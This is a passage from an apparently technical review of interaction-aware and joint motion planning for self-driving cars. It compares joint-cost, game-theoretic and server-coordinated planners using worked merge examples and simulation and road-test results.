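The third case depends on an extra part of the planner, which keeps a running estimate of the probability that the other driver is complying with the joint plan, starting at 50%. Every second, when the car replans, it checks whether the cost of the best joint plan has jumped by more than half. If it hasn't, the probability of non-compliance halves; if it has, the probability of compliance halves. Once backing out would soon require braking harder than 3 metres per second squared, the car continues only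 if the probability of compliance is above 95%. Starting from 50%, reaching that level takes four checks in a row without such a jump. A separate safety monitor, running 100 times a second, brakes if the car can no longer guarantee that it won't cause a collision.

Naumann and colleagues added these safeguards because they recognised that a forecast of cooperation can be wrong, and that the risk is greatest when the planner predicts that someone will yield. They attribute the early yielding to the compliance check, so the run doesn't show how a planner that only minimised the joint cost would have handled the same driver.

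### Interactive Joint Planning on 50 recorded scenes

In a broader test, Chen and colleagues ran Interactive Joint Planning in closed loop on 50 nuPlan scenes from Boston, many with a lot of interaction and complicated road layouts. They compared it with two other planners. The first used the same optimiser but planned only the ego vehicle's motion, treating the forecasts for everyone else as fixed. The second, a simplified version of the tree-based planner TPP, sampled candidate ego trajectories and forecast how others would react to each. All scores run from 0 to 1.

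| Planner | Stays on drivable road | Progress | Avoids at-fault collisions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive Joint Planning | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Same optimiser, others' paths fixed | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Tree-based sampler | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.71 |

The joint planner clearly performed best overall. The version that ignored its influence on others made the most progress and had by far the worst collision score, although under the freezing argument it should have been slow and safe.

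Chen and colleagues call this counter-intuitive and guess that, with several vehicles close by, the fixed forecasts may leave no solution that satisfies all the constraints. Because the collision constraints have some slack, the optimiser then returns a plan that violates them instead of stopping. Chen and colleagues also suspect that the planner overreacts to poor forecasts. If they are right, both failures occur because the planner can't find free space, and the optimiser's design determines whether the car freezes or drives on into danger.

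The comparison with the sampler is harder to interpret because the sampler's low score for staying on the road suggests that coarse candidate trajectories hurt it, a problem unrelated to how it treats other drivers. Comparing two versions of the sampler is more informative, and shows that modelling reactions helped even without joint optimisation. When Chen and colleagues made its forecasts ignore the ego plan, its overall score fell from 0.71 to 0.64 and safety violations increased.

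On inspection, Chen and colleagues concluded that the simulator had wrongly classed the joint planner's few remaining collisions as the planner's fault. They attributed these to nearby vehicles that did not yield during a right turn or a lane change, and found no clear mistake by the planner in any of the 50 scenes. They may be right about fault, but a safe planner has to cope with some mistakes by others, and a joint planner tends to discount the possibility that another driver will fail to yield.

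How much this matters depends on whether the other vehicles reacted to the ego vehicle, which Chen and colleagues don't say. If the other vehicles replayed recorded movements, none of them ever yielded to it, and a collision score of 0.95 is impressive for a planner designed to rely on some cooperation. If they followed a rule that makes cars brake for whatever is in front of them, they cooperated much as the planner assumed, and the score is weaker evidence of how it would perform among human drivers. The complaint about vehicles not yielding fits replayed traffic slightly better, but a simple car-following rule could also explain it, since it may ignore a car that is only partly in the lane.

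### Merges and turns in dense traffic

Liu and colleagues come closer to testing the freezing argument, because they chose scenes in which a car has to merge or turn through traffic and stopped each run after a set time. They compared their reactive planner, which averages over others' responses to each ego plan, with the version whose forecasts ignore the ego plan. They also implemented PRECOG, an earlier network by Rhinehart and others that forecasts and plans jointly. They ran the tests in CARLA, an open-source simulator where they staged dense traffic by hand, and in Simba, Uber's in-house simulator, where scenes started from real drives.

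| Simulator | Planner | Reached goal | Collided | Time to complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | Forecasts ignore ego plan | 46% | 5% | 15.8 s |
| CARLA | Forecasts respond to ego plan | 70% | 5% | 13.9 s |
| CARLA | PRECOG | 12% | 18% | 16.3 s |
| Simba | Forecasts ignore ego plan | 70% | 3.5% | 7.5 s |
| Simba | Forecasts respond to ego plan | 82% | 3.5% | 6.8 s |
| Simba | PRECOG | 21% | 20.5% | 9.4 s |

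A run ended when the car reached its goal, collided or ran out of time, so the table also shows how often each planner got stuck. In CARLA, the planner that ignored its own influence ran out of time in 49% of runs and the reactive planner in 25%. In Simba, the figures were 26.5% and 14.5%. This is good evidence that modelling reactions helps a car get through dense traffic, although the reactive planner still got stuck in a quarter of the CARLA runs.

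The individual runs largely fit the argument. In one left turn across traffic, the planner that ignored its influence on other drivers stayed put even as the oncoming car slowed down for it, whereas the human driver in the original recording had made the turn. In a merge, the same planner drifted towards the edge of its lane without changing lanes, which on a real road could leave other drivers unsure what the car would do.

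Liu and colleagues conclude that the gain did not increase collisions. Each planner had five collisions in the 100 CARLA scenes, a rate of 5%. That result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 11%, so the test could easily have missed a moderate increase in risk. The reactive planner also made other cars brake about 10% more often in CARLA. Some of its extra progress came from slowing them down, as one would expect of a planner that relies on others to make room.

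PRECOG's results show that planning jointly is not enough on its own. It reached the goal least often and collided most. Liu and colleagues suggest this was partly because it has no explicit term for avoiding collisions, and partly because the test traffic was denser than its training traffic. They tested their own implementation of this rival method, so the size of the gap is somewhat uncertain.

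Two smaller experiments help explain why the reactive planner did well. In Simba, the collision rate tended to rise when Liu and colleagues gave less weight to other drivers' costs. This gives some support to a central idea of joint planning, that a car which influences other drivers should consider their costs. The other experiment assumed that drivers know only roughly what the ego vehicle intends, so it based the forecasts on a group of similar ego plans instead of a single one. With the smallest group in CARLA, the success rate fell from 72% to 52% and the collision rate fell from 5% to 1%. Larger groups brought the collision rate back up to 4% or 5%, and Liu and colleagues call the results inconclusive. They are still weak evidence that some of the planner's success may depend on assuming that other drivers know the car's intentions very precisely.

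### Simulated drivers and human ones

In both of Liu and colleagues' simulators, simple rules rather than humans controlled the other cars and made them brake for a hazard ahead. In CARLA, some cars reacted later than others because the distance at which they detected hazards varied, but none closed the gap out of impatience. The tests show that when other drivers do react, a planner that ignores their reactions performs worse. The benefit of joint planning on a real road also depends heavily on how often human drivers would yield, which these tests can't measure.

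The cafeteria trial involved real people, which makes it the best evidence here that humans cooperate with a robot whose planning relies on their cooperation. But a driver at 50 km/h needs far more time and distance to open a gap than a pedestrian needs to step aside. The customers also saw an operator walking close to the robot, and Trautman and colleagues acknowledge that this probably affected how the crowd behaved.

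The nearest recent comparison is the lane-change test of *INTERACT* (Distelzweig and colleagues, 2026). As in Liu and colleagues' results, the car made more progress when its forecasts took its own plan into account, though the scores aren't directly comparable. *INTERACT* gets this benefit by forecasting how other drivers will react to the car's plan, without choosing their trajectories.

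## One shared objective or a separate objective for each driver

The trajectory that a joint planner picks for the other driver is a good forecast only if that driver would choose it too. That depends on what the driver wants and on what they expect the ego vehicle to do.

### What a shared objective is

The ego vehicle follows trajectory x and the other car follows trajectory y. The ego vehicle's cost is Gₑ(x, y) and the other driver's cost is Gₒ(x, y). Each cost depends on both trajectories because either car can get in the other's way.

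The two drivers have a shared objective if a single function F(x, y) ranks the outcomes for both. Each controls only one car, but they always agree on which outcome is better. In a planner like Naumann and Stiller's, F is the sum Gₑ + Gₒ.

Drivers with separate objectives each minimise their own cost. They still avoid each other, since a collision is expensive for both, but neither minds delaying the other. Many real drivers are probably somewhere in between and minimise something like

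own cost + w × the other driver's cost

where w is the weight they give to someone else's delay and discomfort. If w is zero, the objectives are separate. If it is one for both drivers, they share the sum. Psychologists call a person's habitual weighting of their own and other people's outcomes their social value orientation.

Burger (2022), in *Interaction-Aware Motion Planning for Automated Vehicles*, writes that joint planning treats all road users as being "on the same team", each caring about the others' goals as much as its own. He adds that this is often untrue in real traffic, where some drivers care only about their own driving. His criticism also applies to his own work, since this doctoral thesis proposes a joint planner as well as a game-theoretic one.

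### The merge as a table of costs

Suppose each driver in the merge has two options. The costs below are invented, as before, but now include a cost for collisions. The first number in each cell is the ego vehicle's cost and the second is the other driver's.

| | Other driver yields | Other driver keeps speed |
|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle merges | 1, 3 | 100, 100 |
| Ego vehicle waits | 6, 3 | 5, 0 |

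Waiting is slightly worse for the ego vehicle if the other driver yields, because the ego vehicle then ends up behind a slower car. The four totals are 4, 200, 9 and 5. A joint planner picks the lowest, so its plan is to merge and relies on the other driver yielding.

That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no participant can gain by changing only their own. If the ego vehicle waited instead, its cost would rise from 1 to 6, and if the other driver kept their speed, theirs would rise from 3 to 100. The outcome in which the ego vehicle waits and the other driver keeps their speed is also a Nash equilibrium. Merging would then raise the ego vehicle's cost from 5 to 100, and yielding would raise the other driver's from 0 to 3. The first equilibrium is better for the ego vehicle, and the second is better for the other driver. The situation resembles the game of Chicken,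 in which each player wants the other to give way and the worst outcome comes when neither does.

A completely selfish driver may yield, because once the ego vehicle is clearly coming over, the driver's penalty is 3 for yielding and 100 for refusing. To that extent, the claim that joint planning works only if everyone shares an objective is too strong.

Even if the other driver shares the objective, the joint planner also relies on them expecting the merge. Suppose the other driver minimises the total but expects the ego vehicle to wait. Yielding would then raise the total from 5 to 9, so they keep their speed. If the ego vehicle merges, expecting them to yield, the two cars collide, although both were trying to minimise the same total.

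### The 5% threshold

If the ego vehicle doesn't know what the other driver will do, it can still work out when merging is worthwhile. Let p be the probability that the other driver keeps their speed. Then the average costs are

merging: 1 × (1 − p) + 100 × p = 1 + 99p

waiting: 6 × (1 − p) + 5 × p = 6 − p

Merging has the lower expected penalty only if 100p is less than 5, so p must be below 5%. The ego vehicle should merge only if it estimates a probability above 95% that the other driver will yield.

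If the ego vehicle's collision cost is C instead of 100, the threshold is 5/C, or 0.5% when C = 1,000. A real collision is surely much worse than twenty short waits, so a realistic threshold is probably well under 5%.

A joint optimiser never computes p, so it merges whether drivers in this position keep their speed 1% or 60% of the time. The table does exaggerate the danger by treating the merge as a single decision that the ego vehicle can't reverse. A later section works through the same table for a plan that branches.

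The other driver faces a similar calculation. If they think the ego vehicle will merge with probability q, keeping their speed has an average cost of 100q and yielding has a cost of 3, so keeping their speed is better whenever q is below 3%. Even a driver who minimised the total would keep their speed if q were below 2%. Other drivers therefore have a good reason not to make room for a car known for always waiting.

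### When the other driver would rather close the gap

The joint minimum in the merge table is at least an equilibrium, but a joint minimum isn't always one. Suppose the ego vehicle is signalling but hasn't started to move, and the other driver can either open a gap or close it.

| Other driver's choice | Ego vehicle's cost | Other driver's cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the gap | 1 | 3 | 4 |
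| Closes the gap | 8 | 1 | 9 |

A joint planner predicts that the other driver will open the gap, because that lowers the shared objective by 5. A selfish driver closes it, because that lowers their own objective by 2. No threat of a collision deters them, so the joint minimum isn't an equilibrium and the planner's forecast is wrong from the start.

Here the outcome depends on the driver's motives. A driver who gives weight w to the ego vehicle's cost opens the gap if 3 + w is less than 1 + 8w, which is true when w is above 2/7, so moderate consideration is enough. In the earlier table, the driver would prefer letting the ego vehicle in over having it wait only if 3 + w were less than 5w, which requires w above 3/4.

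In some games, called potential games, the minimum of a single suitable function is always an equilibrium. The next section covers traffic situations where this holds.

### Two uses for the same weight

Another reason engineers put other drivers' costs into the planner is to make the ego vehicle more considerate. In one of several attempts that Burger reviews, Sun and colleagues added a courtesy term, which penalises the ego vehicle for raising another driver's cost above its best-case value. In the merge table, the other driver's best-case cost is 0, and letting the ego vehicle in costs them 3. With a courtesy weight of λ, merging costs the ego vehicle 1 + 3λ, so it waits when λ is above 4/3.

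Courtesy of this kind changes the ego vehicle's objective, not whether a particular driver will brake. The planner doesn't have to assume that other drivers are courteous in return.

A joint planner uses the same weights to choose the car's own plan and to predict what other drivers will do. Burger describes a "selfishness factor", from work by Bansal and colleagues, which sets how much the ego vehicle's costs count relative to everyone else's in the joint cost. The weights ηₑ and ηₒ in Interactive Joint Planning work similarly, as in the toy merge with a gap 6 metres too short. An engineer who raises ηₑ to make the car more assertive also makes the planner predict that other drivers will yield more, with no new evidence about them.

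### Planners that solve for an equilibrium

Game-theoretic planners give each driver a separate objective. In their survey *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving*, Lin and Tian (2025) distinguish cooperative driving games, in which vehicles communicate or coordinate to optimise a shared outcome, from non-cooperative games, in which they act independently. They class traffic with human drivers as non-cooperative.

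Drawing up a table of costs is easier than choosing realistic ones. In the merge example from Lin and Tian's survey, one vehicle can yield or accelerate, and yielding earns it a higher reward whether the other vehicle merges early or late. Such a driver would always yield, so the ego vehicle would not need to plan for it accelerating. Lin and Tian note that choices that are best regardless of what others do are rare in realistic traffic.

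For continuous trajectories, the difference between the two approaches comes down to one term. At a smooth joint minimum, no small change in y can reduce the total, so the other driver's trajectory satisfies

∂Gₒ/∂y + ∂Gₑ/∂y = 0

At a Nash equilibrium, it satisfies only

∂Gₒ/∂y = 0

The missing term, ∂Gₑ/∂y, is the effect of the other car's movement on the ego vehicle's cost. A joint planner assumes that the other driver counts this effect in full, and a Nash planner assumes that they ignore it. A driver with weight w counts a fraction w of it.

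*Efficient Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations for Nonlinear Multi-Player General-Sum Differential Games* (Fridovich-Keil, Ratner and colleagues, 2019) introduced iLQGames, an algorithm that solves such games fast enough to use while driving. It starts from a guess at how everyone will move, then approximates the vehicles' motion as linear and each player's cost as quadratic near that guess. This simplified game has an exact solution that the algorithm can compute quickly. The algorithm moves everyone's plan a small step towards that solution and repeats. In a simulated intersection with two cars and a pedestrian, it found a solution in under a quarter of a second.

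The solution the algorithm finds depends on its initial guess. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues simulated three people trying to swap places in a narrow hallway and ran the algorithm from 500 random initial guesses. Nearly all the runs settled into one of three patterns, in each of which one or more people accepted a slightly higher cost to let the others pass. Five runs matched none of the patterns, and in these people came within half a metre of each other, although the intended minimum was one metre. The algorithm is not guaranteed to converge, and if it does, the result may not be an exact equilibrium of the original game.

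*ALGAMES* (Le Cleac'h, Schwager and Manchester, 2021) treats collision avoidance as a hard constraint instead of adding a penalty for collisions. Its solver jointly solves the equations that hold when each driver is doing the best they can, given what the others do. Solving for three cars at a merge took about 90 milliseconds.

The ALGAMES paper tests its method on a crowded motorway merge from 100 slightly different starting positions. With a predict-then-plan system that assumed every other car would keep its speed and direction, the merging car froze in 85% of runs and had to wait for all the traffic to pass. With ALGAMES, it merged between other cars in 96% of runs. These results support modelling how other cars react, but the comparison is with a very crude forecast. The test also included no human drivers, and the other cars seem to have followed the same kind of game as the merging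 car.

### A continuum of equilibria

With hard constraints there can be infinitely many equilibria. When the gap is 6 metres too short, the two cars must together make up 6 metres in order to merge. If the other driver makes up 5 metres, the ego vehicle does best to make up 1, but if the other driver makes up only 1, the ego vehicle has to make up 5. Every split that adds up to 6 is an equilibrium, because neither driver can do less without a collision.

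Le Cleac'h and colleagues found the same thing in a scene with three cars. The solution could shift in several directions and remain an equilibrium, and each of the two main directions made one car better off and others worse off.

ALGAMES picks one solution by giving every driver the same Lagrange multiplier on the collision constraint, which the paper interprets as a kind of fairness. If the costs in the toy merge are *a*² for the ego vehicle and *b*² for the other driver, equal multipliers mean that each supplies 3 metres. A joint planner with equal weights gives the same answer. The two answers match whenever each driver's cost depends only on their own trajectory and the drivers affect each other only through the shared constraint. Giving every driver a separate cost therefore doesn't necessarily change the forecast. The planner may still predict that the other driver will supply half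 the distance, though a real driver has no particular reason to do so.

### Leaders and followers

Another way to choose between equilibria is to decide who moves first. In a Stackelberg game, the leader commits to a plan and the follower chooses the best response. If the ego vehicle leads in the merge table, it merges and the other driver yields. If the other driver leads, they keep their speed and the ego vehicle waits. Each therefore does better by leading. If both act as leaders, they collide, and if both act as followers, the other driver slows down but the ego vehicle doesn't merge.

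The best-known planner of this kind is by Sadigh and colleagues (2016). As Burger describes it, the human responds to the robot's plan, and the robot accounts for that response when planning. The planner produced some recognisably human manoeuvres, such as nudging into the next lane during a lane change. It could also cut drivers off, or speed up before a junction to go first, because it predicted that other drivers would brake. This behaviour results directly from combining a selfish cost with a follower who always responds. Le Cleac'h and colleagues point to an extreme case in which each driver's cost depends only on their own motion. The leader then ignores the risk of collision and leaves the follower to avoid a collision.

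*Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (He, Dong and Li, 2025) drops the assumption that the human is always the follower. In its model, a follower chooses the action with the best worst-case outcome, and a leader assumes that the other driver is a follower. A human driver may start in either role and may switch after watching the self-driving car. The car estimates the driver's current role from their movements and can drive in a way that encourages a switch. It rules out plans with an estimated chance of more than 2% of bringing the cars too close together.

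In each of 1,000 simulations per setting, two cars approached a junction. The self-driving car always started at about 14 km/h, 20 metres from the point where the paths met.

| Simulated driver starts as | Driver's actual chance of switching to the role that fits | Chance the planner assumes | Self-driving car goes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 100% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Leader | 30% | 100% | 78.1% |
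| Leader | 100% | 98% | 78.9% |
| Leader | 100% | 95% | 0% |

When both cars simply played the leader-follower game and the human started as leader, the self-driving car never went first, but with the persuasive planner it usually did. This result changes completely when the assumed chance of switching falls from 98% to 95%. He and colleagues acknowledge that this is because of the 2% safety limit. The limit works much like the 5% threshold in the merge table, and with it a small difference in an estimate of human behaviour can greatly change the outcome.

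There were no collisions in any setting, which He and colleagues take as evidence that the design is safe. But in the second row, the planner's model of the driver was wrong, so its 2% limit was based on the wrong probabilities. Low speeds, frequent replanning and a simulated driver who also tried to avoid a collision probably helped. A person who hadn't noticed the car would be a much harder test. The simulated driver also followed the same type of model that the planner used, with a different value for one parameter.

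### Starting the game from a forecast

In *Driving is a Game*, Distelzweig and colleagues combine a game with forecasts learned from real traffic. Their method, Bayesian Iterative Best Response, starts with five possible trajectories for each surrounding vehicle, which a neural network predicts along with their probabilities. It also generates 128 candidate trajectories for the ego vehicle. It then goes through the vehicles one at a time, starting with the ego vehicle, and updates the weight of each candidate:

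new weight = old weight × exp(c × reward)

The reward is higher if the candidate makes progress and is comfortable, and lower if it collides with or comes close to the likely trajectories of the others. After ten rounds, the ego vehicle follows its best candidate.

The number c is the planner's confidence in the game for that driver. It rises when the driver's recent movements match the game's forecast better than the network's, and falls otherwise. If the driver in the merge doesn't react as the game predicts, the planner relies more on the network's original forecast.

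The starting forecast can determine which equilibrium the planner reaches. In a simplified example using the merge table, if the network predicts a 50% chance that the other driver keeps their speed, the average cost is 50.5 for merging and 5.5 for waiting. The ego vehicle waits, and the other driver's best response is to keep going. If the network predicts a 2% chance, the average cost is about 3 for merging and about 6 for waiting, so the ego vehicle merges and the other driver's best response is to yield. Drivers' usual behaviour in recordings therefore influences who goes first, whereas a purely theoretical choice of equilibrium doesn't take that behaviour into account.

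Distelzweig and colleagues tested the planner on 30 simulated lane changes and on a larger set of ordinary scenes. The other cars were controlled by a neural network trained to drive like people. Scores are out of 100.

| Planner | Lane changes | Ordinary scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Iterative Best Response | 70.0 | 87.4 |
| Same ego candidates, others assumed to keep their speed | 63.4 | 88.5 |
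| GameFormer | 38.0 | 78.1 |

The middle row is the fairest comparison because it uses the same ego candidates. The game raised the score in lane changes and slightly lowered it elsewhere. When a simple car-following rule controlled the other cars, a version of the planner adapted to that traffic scored 84.5 in lane changes, against 84.1 for the simpler planner, so the benefit depends a lot on how the simulated drivers behave. GameFormer's low score is weak evidence about shared objectives because GameFormer is a network that imitates recorded driving and differs from the other two planners in many ways.

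Distelzweig and colleagues replaced their network, which forecasts each vehicle separately, with one that forecasts all of them together. The score fell on all four sets of scenes, from 89.8 to 81.9 on the ordinary ones. They explain that a joint forecast has already settled who gives way to whom, which leaves fewer options open in the game. That is plausible, but the two networks also differ in design and may differ in accuracy.

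### What the game-theoretic planners still assume

All of these planners depend on information about other drivers' objectives. Le Cleac'h and colleagues acknowledge that their planner needs fairly good estimates of the other drivers' cost functions, and suggest inferring them from how those drivers have moved. Bayesian Iterative Best Response rewards each vehicle for its own progress but uses the same reward weights for all of them, so it models every driver as having the same preferences.

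The other driver also has to know the ego vehicle's objective. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Hypergame-based Cognition Modeling and Intention Interpretation for Human-Driven Vehicles*, write that most game-theoretic methods assume human drivers understand every vehicle's true objective, and call this unrealistic. They instead use a hypergame, in which each driver plays the game as they see it. In the merge table, a driver who believes that self-driving cars never push in will keep their speed, which is sensible in the game they think they are playing. The ego vehicle merges because it assumes the driver has seen its intention. They collide because their actions belong to different equilibria.

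Their remedy also has demanding conditions. They consider one human driver surrounded by self-driving cars that communicate with each other and with roadside equipment. The cars learn the weights in the driver's cost function from the person's driving, but are given the driver's destination in advance.

Even with identical software and known cost functions, cars can plan for different passing orders. Le Cleac'h and colleagues had two cars run ALGAMES separately at a merge and deliberately gave them very different initial guesses. In about a third of 100 runs, the cars started with significantly different predictions. In one of these, each car planned to let the other go first, but they resolved the mismatch within 0.2 seconds. By the end, only two runs still had a mismatch. Sometimes one of the equilibria disappeared because it would have needed more braking or more road than was available.

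That is encouraging for two cars that both replan many times a second, but a human driver reacts much more slowly and may not be considering the same options. In the two runs that stayed mismatched, the cars typically kept to their different plans instead of switching back and forth, so more replanning wouldn't necessarily have helped. Le Cleac'h and colleagues suggest that the car should estimate which equilibrium the other driver is following and adopt it. In the merge, the car would watch for signs that the driver intends to keep going, and wait if it sees them.

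These planners also assume that drivers are rational, meaning they choose the best response available to them. A distracted driver may not, and no objective, shared or separate, can represent that. A later section covers uncertainty about reactions more generally.

### What real drivers seem to want

Real traffic provides some evidence that drivers don't all minimise the same thing. *Pride and Prejudice* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) fits a model of lane changes to NGSIM, a collection of recorded traffic. The model gives each driver a reward for things like speed, comfort and distance from other cars, with a penalty for making others brake. It also rewards drivers for communicating through movement, either by edging over to express an intention or by probing the other driver's intention and watching how they respond.

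Adding communication to the model reduced its prediction error by up to 20% for lane changes that drivers had to make. In the fitted model, finding out what the other driver wanted mattered more than expressing one's own intention, and it varied more between drivers. This fits the merge table well, because the table has two equilibria and a driver has good reason to find out which one the other expects before committing to either. Probing would not help a joint planner, because it has already chosen the other driver's response.

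The 20% is the best case, and better prediction doesn't prove that drivers have these motives. Still, the differences between drivers are hard to reconcile with one fixed cost function for everyone.

Li and colleagues also write that human drivers may exploit the caution of self-driving cars and "bully" them, though they cite earlier work for this and don't test it themselves. Drivers could do this without disliking self-driving cars. In the merge table, a purely selfish driver keeps their speed once they think the ego vehicle has less than a 3% chance of merging, and a few weeks of watching cautious cars could convince them that the chance is that low. If so, people would make room for a self-driving car less often than recordings of them driving among other people suggest.

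People don't always follow the equilibrium, even when they have every reason to cooperate. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues tested iLQGames on a small wheeled robot that had to cross a room with two people in it. One person made a sharp right turn that the algorithm hadn't predicted. The robot computed a new solution every quarter of a second, which was fast enough at walking pace for it to change course and keep its distance.

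The cafeteria trial described earlier shows that people make room for a robot, but it can't show why. They might have cared about the robot's progress, or they might have preferred not to be hit. These motives lead to different behaviour when the robot is waiting and poses no threat.

### Does the objective have to be true?

A defender of joint planning could accept most of this and still argue that engineers can use the common sum to forecast how drivers will move, without believing that drivers minimise it. The forecasts are useful if drivers mostly move as predicted, whatever their reasons. Physicists and economists often use simplified models in this way.

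The defence is partly right. In the merge table, a selfish driver yields on seeing the ego vehicle move over, just as the joint minimum predicts. In the toy merge, ALGAMES and a joint planner with equal weights give the same split. If the forecast is wrong, the planner can often correct it at the next replanning cycle.

A measure of accuracy that treats all mistakes alike can't show whether a forecast is good enough for planning. Suppose that nine out of ten drivers yield. A planner that always predicts yielding, and so always merges, is right 90% of the time. But the average penalty is 10.9 for merging and 5.9 for waiting, so the planner would do better by never merging. Merging in front of a driver who keeps going incurs a penalty of 100 instead of 5, while waiting for a driver who would have yielded incurs a penalty of 6 instead of 1.

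The planner's errors are also unlikely to be spread evenly. It searches for scenes with a low total cost, and in many of these someone else makes room, so it will act most readily on forecasts that overestimate cooperation. In the example of the driver who prefers to close the gap, the error is systematic because the joint minimum predicts an open gap for every driver, including those with w below 2/7.

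To make the defence convincing, engineers would need to measure how often drivers yield to self-driving cars in the situations where the joint minimum has them yielding. Data on yielding to human drivers may not be enough, since people may treat self-driving cars differently. Liu and colleagues' planner partly addresses this by fitting its cost function to recordings and turning costs into probabilities. If those probabilities are accurate, the planner can compare p with the threshold, and it doesn't matter whether any driver is really minimising the sum.

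## Where one shared objective is a sound assumption

The criticism by Hagedorn and colleagues concerns cars that do not communicate. If cars exchange radio messages and keep to assigned crossing times, engineers can choose one cost function and make every car act on it. This works even if the people in the cars have different aims, as long as the cars carry out the plan.

Cars can coordinate through a central server or negotiate directly. *Automatic Intersection Management in Mixed Traffic* (Klimke, Völz and Buchholz, 2023) describes a negotiation scheme by Nichting and colleagues. In this scheme, a car that would benefit from changing lanes sends nearby cars a request to keep an area of road free. In the merge, the ego vehicle could send such a request and start to move only once the other car had confirmed it.

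### Scheduling a junction from a server

Researchers at Ulm University and Bosch have developed a server-based scheme over several years. Klimke, Mertens and colleagues (2024, *Real-World Evaluation of two Cooperative Intersection Management Approaches*) tested it at a T-junction on the edge of Ulm, Germany, comparing two planners, one of which searches for the best crossing order.

1. Cameras, radar and lidar at the junction track the traffic, and connected cars send their positions, speeds and routes. A nearby server combines all this into one picture of the scene.
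2. Five times a second, the server considers changes to the usual right of way. Each change names two connected cars and says which goes first. For each set of changes, a learned driver model predicts how everyone would drive over the next 15 seconds.
3. The server discards any set that leads to a collision or the wrong crossing order, and picks the best of the rest.
4. It converts the winning set into time windows for entering and leaving the shared part of the junction, and sends each connected car its own windows.
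5. Each car plans its own motion to fit its windows and checks that it can do so safely. The server can't guarantee that it can.

The score in the third step is

e(P) = −1 s × |P| + Σᵢ ∫ vᵢ(t) / vmax,ᵢ(t) dt

where |P| is the number of changes, vᵢ is the speed of vehicle i and vmax,ᵢ is its speed limit. A car driving at the limit adds one second to the score for every second of the forecast, and a stationary car adds nothing. Each change to the right of way costs one second, so the server makes it only if the traffic as a whole gains more than that.

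This is joint optimisation in much the same sense as Naumann and Stiller's sum, except that the other cars receive their part of the solution as an instruction. A car on the main road may have to slow down for one from the side road, which a selfish planner in that car would not choose.

### Measured gains, and thinner margins

In the real drives, Klimke and colleagues sent three automated cars with safety drivers through the junction in public traffic. The car on the main road had priority over one car turning left across its path and another turning right out of the side road. When the server slowed the main-road car, the other two could cross almost simultaneously. Each saved about 7 seconds compared with driving by the normal rules, while the main-road car rarely lost more than 2 seconds. The average speed rose from under 18 to about 27 km/h.

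The researchers drove this scene 32 times with the server's help and only five times without it. The results show that the scheme can work on a real road, but this scene suits cooperation unusually well, so an ordinary junction would probably gain less.

An earlier version, *Cooperative Behavior Planning for Automated Driving Using Graph Neural Networks* (Klimke, Völz and Buchholz, 2022), used reinforcement learning to train one network to choose every car's acceleration, with a single reward for the whole junction. In simulation, more cars got through than under fixed priority rules or a first-in-first-out scheme, and far fewer had to stop than under the priority rules. If the server finds no workable joint plan, each car goes back to planning for itself.

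A shared objective doesn't by itself make the plan cautious. In 35% of scenes in the 2024 study's simulations of fully automated traffic, the optimising planner let a car enter the shared area less than a second after another had left it. This happened in 4% of scenes without cooperation and in 7% with a planner trained by reinforcement learning. Klimke and colleagues explain that the optimiser treated a gap of zero seconds as safe, and they attribute some of its extra efficiency to the smaller safety distance. They offer the percentages only as rough trends.

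The objective can also be wrong in a less obvious way. In the 2023 version, the reward counted the speed of human-driven cars as well as automated ones. This had the unintended effect of making automated cars stop far short of the junction so that human drivers could cross unobstructed. Klimke and colleagues had to add a penalty for stopping early. The automated cars all shared the same objective, but it rewarded them for holding up the main road whenever a human driver appeared on the side road.

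### Human drivers at the same junction

A human driver receives no time window and doesn't tell the server where they are going, so the server allows for every route they might take that conflicts with the other cars. In the 2023 version, it keeps allowing for all these possible conflicts until the driver is a quarter of the way through the junction.

The optimising planner accepts a change to the right of way only if it doesn't depend on what human drivers do. Human drivers keep their normal priority, and the connected cars change only the order among themselves. The score still includes human drivers' speeds, so the planner takes their delay into account without relying on their cooperation.

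This caution reduces the benefit. When people drove half of the simulated cars, the planners found cooperative manoeuvres in about a third of scenes, compared with the vast majority in fully automated traffic. The 2023 simulations suggest that the benefit grows with the share of automated cars, and that delays fall almost as much for human drivers as for automated cars.

Neither result covers pedestrians or cyclists, because the scheme leaves them out. Simulated drivers also can't show whether real people would understand what the other cars are doing. A driver waiting in the side road might take a slowing car on the main road as an invitation to go, when it is making room for someone else.

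### Late and inaccurate messages

A late message matters more when the system packs the cars more tightly. In *Trajectories and Platoon-forming Algorithm for Intersections with Heterogeneous Autonomous Traffic*, Joshi, Boon and Borst (2023) propose a central controller that gives every vehicle a complete trajectory. Vehicles form close groups before the junction and cross it at the maximum speed. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves "no room for error". At 50 km/h, a car running half a second late is about 7 metres out of place, which is more than its own length.

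The Ulm scheme is more forgiving because each car checks its instructions before following them. Its messages took about 15 milliseconds over a mobile network, during which a car at 40 km/h travels less than 20 centimetres. The simulations included the server's planning time but no communication delay, so they don't show what happens if the connection drops for a second or two. A car that still has room to stop could wait, but one already inside the junction might not be able to.

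Inaccurate positions can do more harm than short delays. Klimke and colleagues measured the errors in their roadside tracking and added similar errors to the simulation:

| Planner | Collision rate, exact measurements | Collision rate, realistic errors |
|---|---|---|
| First in, first out | 0.028% | 0.376% |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 0.083% | 0.091% |

The first-in-first-out scheme had the fewest collisions when information was perfect, but its collision rate rose nearly fourteenfold with realistic errors. These figures overstate the risk of the complete system because they leave out the check that each real car would make before carrying out a plan. They still show that a scheme can look very safe in simulation mainly because every car's position is known exactly.

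### Messages that hold whatever others do

Even an accurate message that arrives on time may describe a plan the sender can't carry out alone. *CoSel* (Li, Que and colleagues, 2026) allows for this, although it mainly addresses a different problem. Recorded drives contain few moments when shared information should change a car's decision, so a planner trained on them has little chance to learn to use it. CoSel therefore keeps shared information out of the planner, which proposes a set of trajectories using only the car's own sensors. A separate selector checks these trajectories against detections and plans from other cars and roadside sensors, then normally picks the safe one closest to the planner's first choice.

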